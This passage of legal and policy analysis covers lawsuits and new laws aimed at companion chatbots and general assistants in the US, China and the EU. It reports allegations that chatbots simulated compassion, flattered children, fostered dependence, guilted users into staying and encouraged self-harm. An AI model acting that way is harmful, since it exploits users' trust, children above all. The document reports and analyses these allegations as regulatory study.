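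Excluding minors' accounts from the sale does not remove what the models may have learned from them. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether anyone should be allowed to sell them. The FTC has ordered companies, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and Rite Aid, to delete algorithms developed from improperly obtained data. Such an order would cover the model, but it would punish the misuse of data, not the manipulation. A new owner could train another model on lawful data to behave the same way.

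### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies only on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing of its dangers. It cites advertisements that present ChatGPT as able to help with farming, health and family businesses but do not mention that it makes mistakes.

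In consumer-protection cases, the breadth of a general-purpose assistant helps the state. A company that promotes one product for almost everything makes many claims about it, and the state can compare each claim with how the product performs. Florida can do this without deciding whether ChatGPT is a companion, a tutor or a medical adviser.

Manipulation is only part of Florida's complaint against OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data, and that its memory, which was on by default, drew users further into conversation by simulating a personal connection. The remaining allegations range from invented facts to assistance with mass shootings. The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.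 Florida could therefore win without a ruling on whether simulated compassion is unlawful.

Florida wants OpenAI to stop presenting ChatGPT as safe and to stop collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September, the state also requested a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as still under deliberation.

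On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated, but each filed in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

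OpenAI responds that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls, break reminders and limits on harmful content. It says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are relevant to how common the alleged harm is, but an average is little guide to the few teenagers who use ChatGPT most. OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. That is a reasonable objection to making policy through lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

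The states ask for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Courts normally fit an order to the violation the plaintiff has proved. Proof that OpenAI misled parents about safety would justify ordering it to correct its claims and perhaps change its product for teenagers, but would be much weaker grounds for restricting which models it may train.

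Demands about particular models could also become outdated before a judgment. Florida's complaint covers versions of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has released newer ones since. An order against a practice, such as pressing users to stay after they say goodbye, would remain relevant longer than an order against a named version.

### Time, proof and reach

The table measures time from the earliest conduct that the refunds or allegations cover. For pending cases, it shows what the plaintiff has asked for.

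| Case | Time from conduct to remedy | What the plaintiff had or has to prove | Does the order reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Epic Games | About six years (January 2017 to March 2023) | Epic charged players without their consent | No AI model; it covers Epic's billing |
| FTC and Amazon | Over six years (June 2019 to September 2025) | Amazon hid terms, lacked consent or obstructed cancellation | No AI model; it covers Prime |
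| FTC and Rite Aid | About eleven years (2012 to December 2023) | Careless use caused substantial injury that customers could not avoid | Yes, it covers algorithms developed from the photographs, and surveillance by facial recognition |
| Garcia and Character Technologies | Under three years (April 2023 to January 2026) | For the main claims, a defect or negligence caused the death | No court order; the case settled |
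| Raine and OpenAI | No remedy announced | For the main claims, a defect or negligence caused the death | The parents seek changes to ChatGPT |
| Kentucky and Character Technologies | No remedy announced | Deception, unfairness or a defective product | The state seeks changes to the app's design and promotion |
| Pennsylvania and Character Technologies | No remedy announced | A character posed as a licensed doctor | The state seeks to stop that conduct in the app |
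| Florida and OpenAI | No remedy announced | Deception or unfairness for the consumer-law claims | Yes, if the court restricts new models |
| Eight states and OpenAI | No remedy announced | Deception or unfairness under each state's law | Yes, if a court grants the demands on model development |

These times include years before any authority acted, so they overstate how long the courts take. Amazon settled 27 months after the FTC sued. But a customer who paid for Prime in 2019 still waited about six years for the settlement, and a chatbot may change many times in that period. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images began to apply about eleven months after the scandal that prompted it, which shows that a legislature can respond to a visible harm faster than an authority that already has the power to act.

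The general clauses reached a game, a subscription, facial recognition and a general-purpose assistant without amendment, which is an advantage over a list of banned products. But the cases seldom produce a decision that other companies must follow. Epic, Rite Aid and Garcia's opponents all settled, and the one clear finding against Amazon concerned the timing of a disclosure. No court in these cases has decided when a chatbot's emotional pressure becomes unlawful.

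A large enough settlement can still change an industry. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children, and to stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has accepted costly limits has good reason to want them applied to everyone, and may then support legislation.

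The eight suits against OpenAI may produce more precedents than usual, since courts in eight states could rule on similar facts. The courts could also disagree, or OpenAI could settle all the suits at once. Another investigation, led by New York and California, may provide better evidence on manipulation. New York's subpoena covers user engagement, retention, and the internal policies governing OpenAI's models, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. The records could include internal experiments on what keeps people using OpenAI's products.

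## Companion chatbot laws: bans for minors, bans on uses and duties on design

Most lawsuits over companion chatbots rely on consumer and liability laws that predate the products. Since 2025, lawmakers in China and the United States have also written rules specifically for companion chatbots. Some rules keep minors off the products or ban one use, such as therapy, while others allow the products but regulate how they behave.

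### The rules and their status

New York's 2025 law imposes few requirements on companies. An operator must have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1701* (2026). It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that (Counsel Stack's *§ 1702* (2026) gives the wording).

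California followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It too requires a suicide protocol, but it requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against certain sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

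On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, it would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. In a veto message published by the California Legislature, Newsom objected that this might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". The objection has some merit, because almost any general-purpose model will produce almost anything after enough attempts. AB 1064 made no exception for chatbots with adequate safeguards, unlike the EU's ban on AI-made intimate images.

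California's next law, SB 1119, does. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct toward children. Several of them are forms of manipulation:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks;
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions;
- asking for purchases that are supposedly necessary to keep the relationship going;
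- expressing romantic interest;
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support;
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

By default, a child gets no push notifications, no more than one hour per session and two hours a day, and a chatbot that does not draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But the law's text lets operators connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. Operators must notify a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

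SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties toward minors. The bill sets no later date for the repeal, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties begin. During those six months, California would have no statutory break reminders for children who use companions, unless another law requires them. A bill to amend the same section was before an Assembly committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

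New York's legislature passed its own bill on minors, S 9051-B, in June 2026. The bill bans features rather than chatbots, so the headline of Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) is misleading. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, emotional appeals and any suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. Fines can reach $25,000 per violation. The bill will take effect on 1 January 2027 if the governor signs it.

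The federal GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The committee reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. The reported text, in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), would require companies to verify the age of everyone with an AI companion account and bar minors, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. It would leave stricter state laws in force. The House passed a separate package on children's online safety in June, and a Senate committee then advanced rival bills that also cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

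China's measures on human-like AI combine a product ban with conduct rules. The ban forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. The conduct rules forbid companies to foster dependence and require a reminder after two hours of use. Five agencies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

In August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act banned offering the public therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The restriction on detecting emotions is a small counterpart to the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work.

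### What makes a chatbot a companion

New York's 2025 law defines AI companions by their design. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) describes a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three features with "and", so a company could escape the law by removing the unprompted questions.

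Marketing also affects whether the law covers a system, because the law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company that sells a general assistant as a work tool could rely on this exclusion.

California instead defines companion chatbots by what they can do. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601*, SB 243 covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". SB 1119 keeps this definition. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot's purpose affects coverage only if an exemption applies. The customer service provision exempts only bots with no other use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, though no court has confirmed this.

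A capability test is practical because an authority can apply it without reading anyone's conversations. But nearly every modern chat assistant can keep a lonely person company, so California's companion law is close to a law on chatbots in general. Its duties, rather than its definition, therefore have to separate harmful products from harmless ones.

The GUARD Act's sponsors changed their test for what counts as a companion chatbot during the committee stage. The original bill covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship or therapy. The reported version's test is based on how a chatbot behaves, and a chatbot can qualify by simulating an emotional interaction with a user who makes "emotional disclosures". A homework assistant could therefore become a companion halfway through a conversation, when a girl mentions her parents' divorce and the assistant replies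 with sympathy. Its provider would have to check every user's age beforehand or make the assistant less sympathetic.

S 9051-B largely avoids the problem of defining companion chatbots by covering any generative AI that converses in natural language and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts research and efficiency tools only if they cannot discuss anything else, which closes a loophole in New York's earlier law.

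China's measures apply to public services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to provide sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). That description clearly fits Replika. It probably also fits a general assistant that stays affectionate for months, but is unlikely to fit one that consoles a user once.

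The Illinois ban depends on the service a company offers. If a company advertises its chatbot as a therapist, an inspector can easily prove it with a screenshot. But the act exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to avoid the ban by calling the same conversations wellness coaching. SB 1119 deals with this better for children, because it targets attempts to diagnose or treat a child, whatever the company calls its service.

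McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

The table applies the rules to the voice-and-camera assistant from the earlier example. In the role of a friend, it is a general assistant that the user has come to treat as a companion.

| Rules | What decides coverage | Staff coach or sales agent | Friend to an adult | Friend to a child |
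|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Human-like emotional interaction | Probably not covered | Probably covered: no fostering of dependence, and a reminder after two hours | The same, and it may not play a partner or relative |
| New York, 2025 law | Design and marketing | Exempt | Notices and a suicide protocol, but only if it has all three features | The same as for an adult |
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | Capability | Exempt if it has no other use | A suicide protocol, and a notice if it seems human | From July 2027, also time limits and measures against romance, flattery and pressure to stay |
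| New York, S 9051-B | Almost any conversational AI | Coach exempt; sales agent exempt only if it cannot discuss other topics | Human-like features only after an age check | None of the listed features |
| GUARD Act | Behaviour | Coach not covered; sales agent covered if it behaves like a companion | Access after an age check | No access |
| Illinois therapy law | The service offered | Not covered unless it offers therapy | Not covered unless it offers therapy | Not covered unless it offers therapy |

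The American rules give a lonely adult only notices, a suicide protocol and perhaps an age check. None of them stops a chatbot from making him feel guilty about leaving. China's rule on dependence could prohibit this if regulators read it strictly.

### How strict the duties are

California and New York both regulate how chatbots behave toward children, but New York's S 9051-B is stricter about lapses. California requires operators to take reasonable measures, so an occasional lapse does not necessarily break the law. S 9051-B forbids features that produce a listed output "at any point" in an interaction, and it contains no defence for careful operators.

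Suppose that a chatbot flatters children in one reply out of 10,000, and that it sends children in New York a million replies a day, 100 of them flattering. If a court counted each of those 100 as a violation, the operator could owe up to $2.5 million a day. In California, the same error rate might be good evidence that the operator's measures were reasonable. A New York court could reduce the penalty by holding that an isolated reply is not a "design feature", but companies cannot be sure that one would.

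Both lists would probably cover one tactic from the experiment on chatbot farewells, the plea that the chatbot exists only for the user. New York's list would probably miss the tactic that kept people longest, a hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, because the hint makes no emotional appeal. California's rule against discouraging breaks might cover it, if a court accepts that arousing a child's curiosity as the child leaves discourages a break. That rule describes an aim rather than a type of sentence, so it has a better chance of covering tactics that nobody has listed.

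Memory is a harder case. S 9051-B bars a chatbot from using what a child said about health or personal matters in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. This prevents a company from using a child's past secrets to build attachment. But if a child mentioned self-harm on Monday, the chatbot could not take that into account on Tuesday. California's default also switches memory off but exempts information needed to keep the child safe, which seems the better rule.

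### The argument over shutting minors out

Like other product bans, the GUARD Act would not require proof of harm. The government would only have to show that a company let a minor use an AI companion. SB 1119 also lets public prosecutors act without proving injury, but a family that sues over emotional harm must prove serious emotional distress.

Supporters of a ban can also point out that notices are weak protection. The California committee quotes research suggesting that users often know a companion is not a person and become attached anyway. It also cites a letter from 42 attorneys general, which relays parents' reports that chatbots, in conversations with children, claimed to be human and to feel abandoned. Such reports show that this conduct occurs, but not how often.

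Critics reply that a ban also removes help. In the research quoted by the committee, users describe benefits including comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement. Without a chatbot, a teenager who cannot talk to her parents may have nobody to talk to. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, argues that blanket bans and age verification are failed ideas from social media policy. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Newsom defended his veto on similar grounds, saying that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely.

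This argument is stronger against a ban on general assistants than against a ban on simulated lovers. A 14-year-old who can still ask a chatbot for advice loses little if it may not declare its love. China's measures and SB 1119 both make roughly this distinction. The GUARD Act does not, because emotional disclosures can be enough to bring a chatbot under its ban.

Every rule that treats minors differently also raises the question of how a company knows who is a minor. Some ways of checking age require more of adults than others.

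- The GUARD Act rejects a self-declared birth date and accepts verified identification, or age data that a bank, app store or operating system derives from it. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners pass the check.
- S 9051-B requires a choice of methods, at least one of which must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.
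- SB 1119 relies mainly on an age bracket that parents set on a child's device. An operator can skip the check if it gives every user the protections meant for children.

Even fairly accurate age checks wrongly block many adults. Suppose a service has a million users and a tenth are minors, which is close to the share among Character.AI's American accounts. A check that misjudges 5% of each group would block 95,000 minors and let 5,000 through. It would also block 45,000 adults, about a third of everyone blocked. Those adults would have to provide further proof of age to use a product that some of them use because it lets them stay anonymous.

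California's device signal avoids most of this because it doesn't identify the user, but it fails if parents never set it or if a teenager uses someone else's laptop. Companies could avoid the check altogether by protecting everyone. Few will, because adults would also face the two-hour limit until the operator actually knew they were adults.

The objection most relevant to choosing between a ban and a conduct rule is that a ban would lead teenagers to have the same conversations elsewhere. The GUARD Act and S 9051-B would also cover the large general assistants, so the remaining alternatives would be foreign apps and open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Fewer teenagers would use these, but those who did would have fewer safeguards. A conduct rule that keeps children on a supervised product has an advantage here, provided that someone checks whether companies comply.

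### What companies did and what nobody has measured

Character.AI made the biggest change, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The California committee also lists steps by the makers of general assistants, but none of these steps barred minors. OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their children's and receive alerts about acute distress. Meta added parental controls and daily time limits, Google tightened its content rules for teenagers, and xAI introduced a children's mode for Grok.

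The difference makes commercial sense. A company that sells only companionship has little to offer minors without the relationship, whereas a general assistant can still help with homework. Time limits and a ban on romance cost the maker of a general assistant much less than a ban on minors would. This may also explain why OpenAI supported SB 1119, which it described as pairing "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher.

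The effects of individual rules are hard to separate. Character.AI's announcement that it would exclude minors came 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243 and one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. The company was also facing lawsuits over children's deaths. No law in force required this change, so the threat of liability and future bans probably mattered more than any existing duty.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many of the excluded teenagers stopped using companions, how many moved to another chatbot, and how many lost a source of help. A useful study would track both companion apps and general assistants. Suppose, with invented figures, that weekly use of companion apps among teenagers fell by 14 percentage points after a ban, while their emotional use of general assistants rose by 10. Data from companion apps alone would make the ban look like a large success, although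 most of the use had only moved to assistants.

Such comparisons will be difficult because the laws are new and enforced differently. SB 243 has been in effect for less than a year, China's measures have applied for under five months, and the strictest American rules have not taken effect. Only the attorney general would enforce S 9051-B, while families can sue in California. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that China's regulators hold providers liable. If companions turn out to be safer in one place, the reason may be who enforces the rules rather than the type of rule.

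The first official figures should come from California, where operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. These figures will need careful interpretation, because a rise in referrals to crisis lines could mean that chatbots are detecting distress better or that more of their users are in distress.
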